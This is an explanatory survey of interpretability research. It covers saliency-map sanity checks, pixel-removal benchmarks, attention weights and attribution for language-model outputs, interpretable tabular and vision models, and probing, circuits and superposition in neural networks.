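Researchers had often judged saliency maps by whether they looked right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of an ImageNet network with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back to the input. After each stage, they computed new maps for the same photographs and compared them with the original maps. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change a lot once the learned weights are gone.

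Randomizing the network changed plain gradient maps and those of Grad-CAM, a method that finds important regions from the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass and produces crisp outlines, gave almost the same picture for the random network as for the trained one. Integrated gradients still showed a recognizable bird after several stages of randomization, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original.

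In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, which made the network's answer look well founded.

Some of these maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing routine that uses no model or training. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance using a network with a single convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units stays the same across an even surface and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even if the weights are random.

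Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already objected to an earlier version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They blamed two choices in the comparison. Taking absolute values had made a pixel that counts for an answer look the same as one that counts against it. Also, nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline these pixels score zero for every network. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation, which was above 0.8 even for two random lists when half their entries were shared zeros. Without the black pixels, the correlation between networks fell to about 0.4, and with the signs restored it fell to zero. Sundararajan and Taly added that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy, and agreed that the visual display needed more work.

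The choice of images also matters. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that if a picture contains one centred object, the correct map and a random network's map may both highlight it. They therefore placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes, in this case the espresso. With both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient, the untrained network's maps covered both pictures, while the trained network's maps covered only the espresso. Both methods therefore passed, and they concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

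In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues found that the test gives high scores to noise. A method that produced only random speckle would score very well, because random speckle doesn't resemble any other map. They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers can use it, trained or random, so the lake should stay dark on the map. In their occlusion tests, Guided Backprop and LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although Guided Backprop does worse than both in the randomisation test. Some of the team had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result.

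The replies weaken the case for discarding a method because it failed, but they don't justify judging a map by how it looks. Yona and Greenfeld explicitly accept that an explanation of a network has to depend on the network.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see how much worse the network does. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed why the result is hard to interpret. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the necessary information, so most of the original drop came from the altered images being unlike those the first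 network was trained on.

Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore includes retraining:

1. Use the method under test to score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. The larger the drop, the better the method has found pixels that matter.

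Breiman's hepatitis example used a similar check on two columns instead of thousands of pixels. Hooker and colleagues ran theirs on three large image collections. On all of them, at every level of removal, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than choosing pixels at random. They also did no better than an edge filter. Two other methods did far better than random choice. Both compute a map for each of 15 noisy copies of the photograph. One then averages the squared scores, and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues didn't know why these methods worked so well.

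One problem with ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores. Another is that the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, a grey silhouette of the bird remains, which might help explain how a method can do worse than chance.

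Blurry maps also have an advantage. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing finished maps in ways that cannot add information about the network often improved their ROAR scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a similar effect on CIFAR-10's small images. When integrated gradients chose which pixels to remove, accuracy held until 70% of the pixels were gone. Methods with smooth maps did much better, and smoothing a sharper map brought it up to their level. A smooth map removes whole patches, including neighbouring pixels that carry the same information, which a speckled map leaves in place.

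So a poor ROAR score may mean that a method chose the wrong pixels, or that it chose the right ones and left their neighbours in place. A method's mathematical guarantees don't settle which explanation is right either. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that integrated gradients satisfy their axioms and still do badly on ROAR.

### Words and attention weights

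Explanations made of words are easier to understand than those made of pixels, because a reader knows what "waste" means in a list of reasons. Ribeiro's team used LIME on a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. "Posting" was among the highest-scoring words, though it came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. It appeared in about a fifth of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism.

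Replacing a word is no easier than replacing a pixel. LIME deletes words, but deleting "not" from "the film was not bad" reverses the meaning and leaves an ordinary sentence. Integrated gradients works on the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words, and its usual baseline sets these numbers to zero, which doesn't correspond to any word.

Many text networks seemed to offer a way around this, because they compute weights that look like an explanation. In a network with attention, each position in the text receives a weighted average of information from other positions. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for the transformer, the type of network behind current language models:

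Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Q, K and V are three lists of vectors computed from the text, and d is the number of entries in each vector in Q and K. The product of a vector in Q with one in K measures how well two positions match. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and each weight determines how much a vector in V contributes to a weighted average. Researchers often coloured the words of a sentence by these weights and presented the result as an explanation of the network's output.

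Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied smaller networks with a single attention layer and found that the attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out a word. They also searched for different weights that would give the same prediction. For one negative film review, the network had put most of its attention on "waste", but they could shift that attention to words like "was" with almost no change in the output.

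Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network computes its attention weights from the text, so choosing new ones by hand for each review doesn't produce a working alternative model. When they trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention, the new weights were less useful than the originals as a guide for a simpler model. They also found datasets on which giving every word equal weight barely reduced accuracy. Attention added little on those datasets, so they could not be used to test whether it explains anything.

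*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the later position as that the value of attention depends on what one means by an explanation and how one tests it. Attention weights may qualify if an explanation only has to be one plausible account among several, but Jain and Wallace's alternative weights count against them if it has to be the only account that fits the prediction. Attention is also harder to interpret in large transformers because each position contains information from others after the first layer, so a high weight on the position of "waste" may reflect information from another word.

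### When the output is a long text

An image classifier gives one score for each class, and a loan model gives one probability. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the answer so far. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 300, measuring the effect of each prompt token on each answer token would give 30,000 scores, not counting the effects of earlier parts of the answer on later ones.

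Shilpika and colleagues reduce this to one score per prompt token by treating the whole answer as a single event. For the prompt p, the answer r and the token at position μ, the score is

A_μ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with token μ unknown) ].

Suppose the prompt is "Name the capital of France" and the model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.9. If the last word is unknown, suppose the model gives "France" a 10% probability there and would almost never answer "Paris" for another country. The probability of "Paris" then falls to about 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the score of "France" is log(0.9/0.09) = log 10 ≈ 2.3. If "the" is unknown, the model can predict it from the other words, so its score is close to zero.

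The method averages over all the tokens that could stand in that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns them, so it avoids an arbitrary replacement. This is like filling in a missing column using only patients who match on the other columns, and it has similar consequences. If a prompt mentions France twice, each mention may be easy to guess from the other, so both may get low scores even though the answer depends on them. The full calculation is also large, covering five million altered prompts for a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

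A single score for each prompt token also doesn't show which part of the answer depended on that token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so taking the logarithm makes A_μ a sum over the whole answer. A word in the prompt might make the answer's first paragraph much more likely and its last one less likely, and the two effects could cancel out.

Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on eight models and seven prompts. They claim only that it describes how the probability of the text depends on the prompt, not how a model reaches its answer. One could also ask the model to write out its reasoning, which is much easier to read than a table of scores, but Atakishiyev and colleagues caution that it is still unclear whether such reasoning reflects how the model produced its output.

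## Can a model of images or text be built so that people can read it directly?

Researchers can try to build models that need no separate explanation, instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models, and that doing so usually loses no accuracy. The evidence for this is good for most tabular data. For images and text, people mean something weaker by "interpretable", and the models lose more accuracy or need more computing.

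### Rudin's argument

An explanation that matched a black box in every respect could replace it, so a simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of defendants, a given defendant can't tell whether they belong to the other 10%. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the surrogate uses the same columns as the model. Race is correlated with age and criminal record, so a surrogate could reproduce many predictions from race even if the model never uses it. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica mistook a surrogate's use of race for the model's own in its analysis of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

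COMPAS is also her main example of needless complexity. It can require more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

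On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar error rates. An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, a rule must correct at least 1% of the cases to be included. Unlike CART, CORELS searches until it can prove that no other list of rules has a lower total.

Many researchers still assume that more accurate models are less interpretable, and the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this as the general tendency. Rudin objects to a well-known chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the US defence research agency, because its axes have no units and it isn't based on data. She also asks whether it is fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

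She proposes a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### How simple can a model of a table be?

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested models that use a single column. His program, 1R, divides each column into ranges or categories, predicts the most common answer in each, and keeps the column with the fewest training errors. He compared it with C4.5 on 16 datasets, five of which appear below.

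| Dataset | Always guessing the most common answer | One column (1R) | C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Mushrooms | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Thyroid disease | 95.2% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Hepatitis | 79.4% | 76.3% | 81.2% |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

On average, 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate. Without the chess data and a small soybean disease dataset, the gap was 3.1 points. In *Elaboration on Two Points*, Holte (2006) recalls that nobody had suspected one level of a tree could achieve most of C4.5's accuracy. In a follow-up study, two-level trees did better than C4.5 on four of 15 datasets.

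*In Defense of C4.5* (Elomaa, 1994) questioned whether the datasets were representative and replied that small differences in accuracy can still be significant. On the thyroid data, for example, 1R made about three times as many errors as the tree. Similar scores can also mean that neither model has learned much, since on the hepatitis data 1R did worse than predicting that every patient survives.

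David Hand collected similar evidence in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*. On the datasets he examined, a simple linear classifier achieved at least 85%, and usually over 90%, of the best known method's improvement over a baseline. For example, if the baseline is wrong in 30% of cases and the best method in 10%, a linear model with 90% of the improvement is wrong in 12%.

Recent comparisons mostly agree, at least when they include GAMs. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other common models on 20 tables and found no strict trade-off. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) includes TabICL, a large neural network trained in advance on many tables. TabICL scored 0.8440, against 0.8439 for the boosted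 trees of CatBoost and 0.8430 for an explainable boosting machine, the type of GAM that descends from the pneumonia study. The GAM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, and TabICL took about 19 minutes.

The choice of interpretable model matters, though. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best. For yes-or-no questions, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset hardly helped to predict which would do best on it. The comparison included no black-box models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using an interpretable one.

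On some tables, traditional readable models do score well below boosted trees. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tables by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. On one table, logistic regression scored 0.476, a decision tree 0.844 and XGBoost's boosted trees 0.942. On another, the scores were 0.224, 0.448 and 0.638. The comparison had no GAMs, and the paper's own interpretable network nearly matched XGBoost on the second table, with 0.634. But anyone who had tried only the traditional readable models on these two tables would have found a real trade-off between readability and performance.

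### Why noise favours simple models

Rudin explains the usual result with the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for the fact that many different models can be about equally accurate. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ },

where F contains all the models under consideration, L is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is a tolerance, such as one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to this set.

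They argue that the set is often large because outcomes are noisy, meaning that the columns don't fully determine them. Two patients with identical records may differ in whether they survive. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases, and somebody then flips a random 20% of the labels. The model's error rises to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%. The variance of its error on a single case, p(1 − p), rises from 0.048 to 0.177.
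2. Because of the extra variance, a model's error on the training data is a worse guide to its error on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out data, and switch to simpler models, such as shallower trees.
4. Among simpler models, a larger share is close to the best. With ten yes-or-no columns, there are 40 possible trees with one split and 12,960 with two full levels, and most of the additional trees are bad. Semenova and colleagues observed the effect on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

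Noise also shrinks the differences between models. A model that is wrong in 10% of cases with clean labels is wrong in 26% after the flipping, and the better model's lead over it falls from 5 percentage points to 3.

If many models are about equally good, some of them are probably simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which researchers can prove that a simple model exists before finding it. As a rough check, Rudin and colleagues suggest running several very different algorithms and seeing whether they perform alike. The eight methods that Cooper's team tried on the pneumonia records performed alike.

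The explanation gives much less hope for a directly readable model of images. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin calls computer vision and language "non-noisy" problems, because whether a photograph contains a chair, for example, is not a matter of chance. She accepts that very complex networks dominate both fields and says the Rashomon effect may be weaker there.

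Noise can't be the whole explanation, however. Predicting the next word of a text is noisy, since many words could follow "the patient was", and large networks are still far better at it than simple models. Predicting death from a chest X-ray is about as noisy as predicting it from a patient record, but nobody expects a scorecard of pixels to do it well. Rudin's argument also requires that simple models can approximate the complex ones. They can't with pixels, but they often can with meaningful columns, because someone has already recognised the things the columns describe.

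### Five pixels

People usually make a model of tabular data readable by limiting the number of columns it uses. An ImageNet classifier limited in the same way might use only five yes-or-no tests, each on a single pixel. The results can form only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the classifier can predict at most 32 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. If all categories are equally common, it is wrong at least 96.8% of the time.

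Such a tree would also explain nothing, because a threshold on one pixel means even less in a photograph than in the short trees for handwritten digits. Rudin takes this as a reason for each field to define interpretability for itself. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) similarly argue in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that a tree's tests of single variables are too limited for images and text.

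So researchers kept the deep network and tried to make its last steps readable. Because they needed units larger than pixels, they tried using parts of training images and named concepts.

### Prototypes

Experts who identify a bird often point to its parts and say what they resemble. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, built this into a network called ProtoPNet. They trained it to recognise 200 species of bird, with ten prototypes for each species. A prototype is a small part of a training photograph, such as the head of a particular clay-colored sparrow. The network classifies a new photograph as follows:

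1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 positions, each described by 128 numbers.
2. The network compares each of the 2,000 prototypes, also a list of 128 numbers, with all 49 positions. If d is the distance between two lists, their similarity is log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)], where ε is a very small constant. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2 and a distance of 1 scores 0.7.
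3. For each prototype, only the best-matching position counts.
4. The network multiplies the 2,000 similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

Training regularly replaces each prototype with the nearest list of numbers from a real training photograph of the same species, so there is always a picture to show for it. The resulting model is close to a scorecard, with items like "looks like this head" in place of "time in current job". The similarities to the prototypes are part of the calculation that produces the answer, unlike a heatmap computed afterwards.

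Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six standard networks as its first stage. Compared with the same networks without prototypes, its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower (78.0% against 81.5%) to about 3 points higher (78.0% against 75.1%). The photographs were cropped around the birds, which made the task easier.

The network may not judge what "looks" alike as people do, because it compares lists of numbers produced by earlier layers that nobody can read. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues changed photographs so slightly that people wouldn't notice, and made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's belly. Compressing the image files could also change the similarities. Even an ordinary match doesn't show whether the network responded to colour, shape or texture, so Meike Nauta and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 for measuring how much each of these matters to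 a prototype.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested such explanations on people in 2022. Participants often rated the similarity between a prototype and the matching part of a photograph differently from the network, and they tended to find the explanations convincing even when the network was wrong. Readable scores do little to prevent this if people can't check how the network assigned them.

### Named concepts

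Another approach is to make the network fill in a table first. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues called this a concept bottleneck model in 2020. It has the form

prediction = f(g(x)),

where g turns an image x into scores for named concepts, and f predicts the answer from these scores alone. For knee X-rays, the ten concepts included bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and the answer was the severity of arthritis. The pneumonia records came about in a similar way, except that a person had looked at the X-ray and filled in "lung infiltrate".

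A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that score and get a new prediction. In Koh's experiments, such corrections made the predictions considerably more accurate. The bottleneck cost no accuracy for the knees, where the typical error was about 0.42 grades, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. For the 200 bird species, it depended on how the team trained the two parts:

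| Training | Errors on birds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% |
| Both parts together | 19.9% |
| Each part separately | 24.0% |

Joint training may do better because the concept scores then carry information beyond the concepts themselves. A score for "black wings" is a number between 0 and 1, and the network could learn to give crows 0.91 and ravens 0.97. The last part of the network can use that difference to tell the species apart, although a reader would take both numbers to mean "yes". Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leakage in 2021. They gave a model only two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The model could then tell whether other digits were odd or even with better than chance accuracy, although the correct answer for both concepts was "no" for all of those digits.

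Forcing each score to be exactly 0 or 1 removes most of this hidden information. But the model can then use only the listed concepts, so it becomes less accurate if the list is incomplete.

People also have to label the concepts. The bird model used 112 concepts, and the labels were so unreliable that Koh's team gave every bird of a species the same ones by majority vote. In 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this labelling by having a language model propose the concepts and a network trained on captioned images score them. Their model reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary network of the same type. The same year, An Yan and colleagues reported that large sets of machine-written concepts work about as well as large sets of random words. This suggests that a model can be accurate even when its concept names are wrong, so the names may not explain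 its predictions.

Rudin and colleagues claim that interpretable networks for vision don't sacrifice accuracy, and they count prototype networks as members of the Rashomon set. On the bird images, these networks belong to the set if the tolerance θ is about 3.5 points. They differ more from tabular models in how much of the calculation people can read. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can follow, from partially interpretable ones. A model made of three rules about age and prior offences is fully interpretable. ProtoPNet and concept bottlenecks are interpretable only after the network has recognised the head or the bone spur, and recognising such features is most of the task with images.

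### Text: classifying and writing

Readable models are quite good at sorting texts into categories. A logistic regression can give weights to pairs of words as well as single words, so that "very funny" and "hardly funny" count differently. In 2012 Sida Wang and Christopher Manning used a linear model of this kind to judge whether film reviews were positive, and it was right 91.2% of the time. In 2019 a large transformer called XLNet reached about 96%. The linear model makes more than twice as many errors, but anyone can look up its weight for "hardly funny". Because it has a very large number of weights, a single prediction is easier to follow than the whole model, as with the hospital readmission model.

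A model that writes text is much harder to make readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists several ways to train a network so that its insides are easier to follow, including limits on its active features, its weights or its attention. In a study published in November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models, called weight-sparse transformers, on Python code. They forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each unit has only a few connections for a person to follow.

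One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. Gao's team deleted every part of the network that the task didn't need. The remaining part was small enough to describe in a sentence: two units in an early layer detect a quotation mark and identify its kind, and a later attention step copies the kind to the place where the quoted text has to end. For tasks like this, the necessary parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

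The team could also use such a description to predict the network's mistakes, which few explanations of language models have done successfully. In another task, the network estimated how deeply brackets were nested by averaging over the preceding text. The team predicted that long lists would make the network fail by diluting this average, and the network did fail on long lists.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and they couldn't keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They explained the network's behaviour only on simple tasks they had chosen, not the whole model. Seet and colleagues report that an earlier method, which penalises long connections between units, also works only on small tasks, where it makes networks more modular with a slight loss of performance.

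Concept-based models are much larger. In 2025 Chung-En Sun and colleagues added a concept bottleneck to language models. Their classifiers were nearly as accurate as ordinary models. In the models that generated text, the named concepts covered only a few properties, such as topic or sentiment, and unnamed units carried the rest of the information.

In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The company was co-founded by Julius Adebayo, who led the sanity checks on saliency maps. The model sends information through about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 that it finds by itself during training, and a remainder. According to the company, more than 84% of what determines each token passes through the concepts, and the model performs about as well as others trained on two to seven times as much text. If these figures hold up, it loses far less efficiency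 than weight-sparse transformers do. But the concepts it finds by itself have no names, so researchers have to work out what they mean afterwards, as they do with the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder. Named concepts can leak here too, and a person can't check a sum over thousands of them by hand.

Rudin's proposed law would therefore affect companies differently depending on what their models do. A company that sells a model for scoring defendants might have to replace it with a few rules. One that sorts complaints by topic would at least have to try a linear model. But a company whose product writes text could keep its black box, because nobody has built a fully interpretable model that writes as well.

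## What do researchers study when the inputs do not explain the model?

If a network that labels a photograph "dog" has anything like a table's named columns, such as one for fur or one for a snout, it is in the hidden layers. Hinton and Elman had studied the hidden layers of networks with at most 150 hidden units. From 2009, researchers tried the same with deeper networks, and eventually with language models that have billions of parameters.

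### Pictures of single units

In 2009 Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues in Montreal looked for the image that activates a given hidden unit most strongly. In symbols, they searched for

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and ρ limits the size of the pixel values. Without the limit, one could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the gradient changes the pixels. On handwritten digits, units in higher layers preferred more complicated shapes than those in the first layer, and different random starting images usually led to much the same result.

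In the paper that introduced saliency maps, Simonyan and colleagues also generated images for whole ImageNet categories by adjusting pixels to raise the network's score for each category. In 2015 a team at Google found that the images their network produced for "dumbbell" included a muscular arm, presumably because the training photographs had rarely shown a dumbbell without a weightlifter.

Zeiler and Fergus used real photographs instead. For each learned filter, they picked the nine image regions that activated it most and ran the activations backwards through the network to find the pixels responsible. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. This also showed that one filter in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background, although its nine regions had seemed to have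 nothing in common. The pictures also revealed poorly used filters in the first layers of the 2012 network. Zeiler and Fergus made these filters smaller and placed them closer together, which lowered the error from about 18% to 16.5%.

The method has two weaknesses. The nine images that activate a filter most strongly reveal little about what activates it moderately, which is the more common case. It is also unclear whether single units are the right things to study. In a late 2013 paper, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most activated random mixtures of units looked as coherent as those that most activated single units. But in 2017, David Bau and colleagues found that single units matched labelled concepts much more often than random mixtures did. So single units are somewhat special, but a mixture of units, which is a direction in the space of a layer's activations,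 can also have a meaning.

### Testing for a human concept

A doctor or a zoologist may already have a concept in mind, such as whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. Attributions to pixels can't answer this, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Been Kim and colleagues proposed a method that can, called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors):

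1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped patterns, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the stripes, stands for the concept.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute the gradient of the zebra output with respect to the layer's activations and multiply it by v. A positive result means that a little more "stripes" would raise the zebra score.
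5. Report the share of zebra photographs with a positive result.

For a layer of two units, suppose v = (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), the result is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, so stripes raise the zebra score. If the gradient for another is (0.5, −1), the result is −0.2, so stripes lower it. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs give a positive result, the concept's score is 0.9. Any two sets of pictures yield some direction, so the team repeated the procedure with many random sets and discarded concepts whose scores were consistent with chance.

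The researchers tested TCAV on networks trained on photographs with captions written into the picture. Some of the captions were wrong, so the researchers could establish whether a network relied on the caption or on the rest of the image. The TCAV scores matched what they found. People who tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps were right 52% of the time, which is about chance.

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and can illustrate with examples. Kim and colleagues listed finding concepts automatically as future work. The examples may also share something besides the intended concept, so if all the striped pictures are fabrics, v may partly represent cloth.

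### Probes: present or used?

Researchers studying language used a related technique, called probing, on a large scale between about 2016 and 2019. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer contains information about that property. Barez and colleagues describe the result of this work as a rich catalogue of what activations contain, covering syntax, meaning and sentence length.

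But a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave every word an arbitrary label, which the network could not have learned, and trained probes to predict it. A probe with one hidden layer still got more than 90% right, because it had memorised the label for each word. The same kind of probe scored about 97% on real parts of speech, so it could have reached most of that score even if the network had learned no grammar.

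Even if the information is there, the network may not use it, just as a fitted model can ignore some columns of a table. Sawant and Krejčí point out that probing does not resolve whether the network uses it. In 2020, Yanai Elazar and colleagues addressed this question by removing a property from the activations of the language model BERT and checking whether its predictions got worse. They found only a weak relationship between how well a probe could detect a property and how much removing it hurt the predictions, so researchers have to change something inside a network to find out what it uses.

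### Circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed a more ambitious programme of reading the weights between layers to explain how units in one layer compute units in the next, as Rumelhart and colleagues had done in 1986 for a network with six inputs. It called such a group of connected units a circuit.

One of their examples is a car detector in InceptionV1, an ImageNet network. It receives input from units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window unit are positive at the top of the detector's field of view and negative at the bottom, and the weights from the wheel unit are the reverse, so the detector responds to windows above wheels. This explains a computation on images, and anyone can check the explanation against the weights. In 2021 the same group wrote the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand from their own description of it, and the handmade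 units behaved much like the learned ones.

In the next layer, though, the network spreads the car detector's signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Units like these are called polysemantic, and they make circuits hard to interpret because a strong weight from such a unit might relate to its response to cats or to cars.

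The problem is worse in language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it seems rare for a unit in these models to correspond to one clean property. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by studying larger parts of the model. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues examined how the language model GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between words. But a single head can also do many unrelated jobs, and their explanation covers only one type of sentence.

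### Three learned features in two units

Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic units by hypothesizing superposition, in which a network represents more learned features than a layer has units by giving the features overlapping directions. They were not the first to suggest this, but they built small networks in which researchers can observe it.

Take a layer with two units and three learned features: "snout", "wheel" and "grass". Two directions can be at right angles in a plane, but three can't, so the best one can do is space them 120 degrees apart:

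snout = (0.87, 0.5), wheel = (−0.87, 0.5), grass = (0, −1).

When several learned features are present, their directions add up. The next layer can compute the strength of each feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching component of that feature's direction and adding the products. For a picture with only a snout, the result for "snout" is 0.87² + 0.5² = 1, and the result for "wheel" is −0.87² + 0.5² = −0.5. The −0.5 is interference, and it equals the cosine of the 120-degree angle between the two features' directions.

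| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Snout reading | Wheel reading | Grass reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snout | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| wheel | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| grass | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| snout and wheel | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the interference is negative, so the function max(0, x) removes it and the answer is exactly right. With a snout and a wheel, both readings drop to half their correct strength. With all three, the directions cancel and the layer looks the same as it would for an empty picture.

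Superposition works better than leaving a feature out when the learned features are sparse, meaning rarely present, because its errors occur when two or more appear together. If each is present in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, that happens in about 3 pictures out of 10,000, whereas leaving out "grass" would cause an error in 100. If each is present in half of all pictures, both schemes fail half the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions.

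The example also shows why a single unit can be confusing. Unit 2 has an activation of 0.5 for a snout and 0.5 for a wheel. Someone who looked only at that unit would conclude that it detects snouts and wheels, and might look for something dogs and cars have in common, even though there need not be anything.

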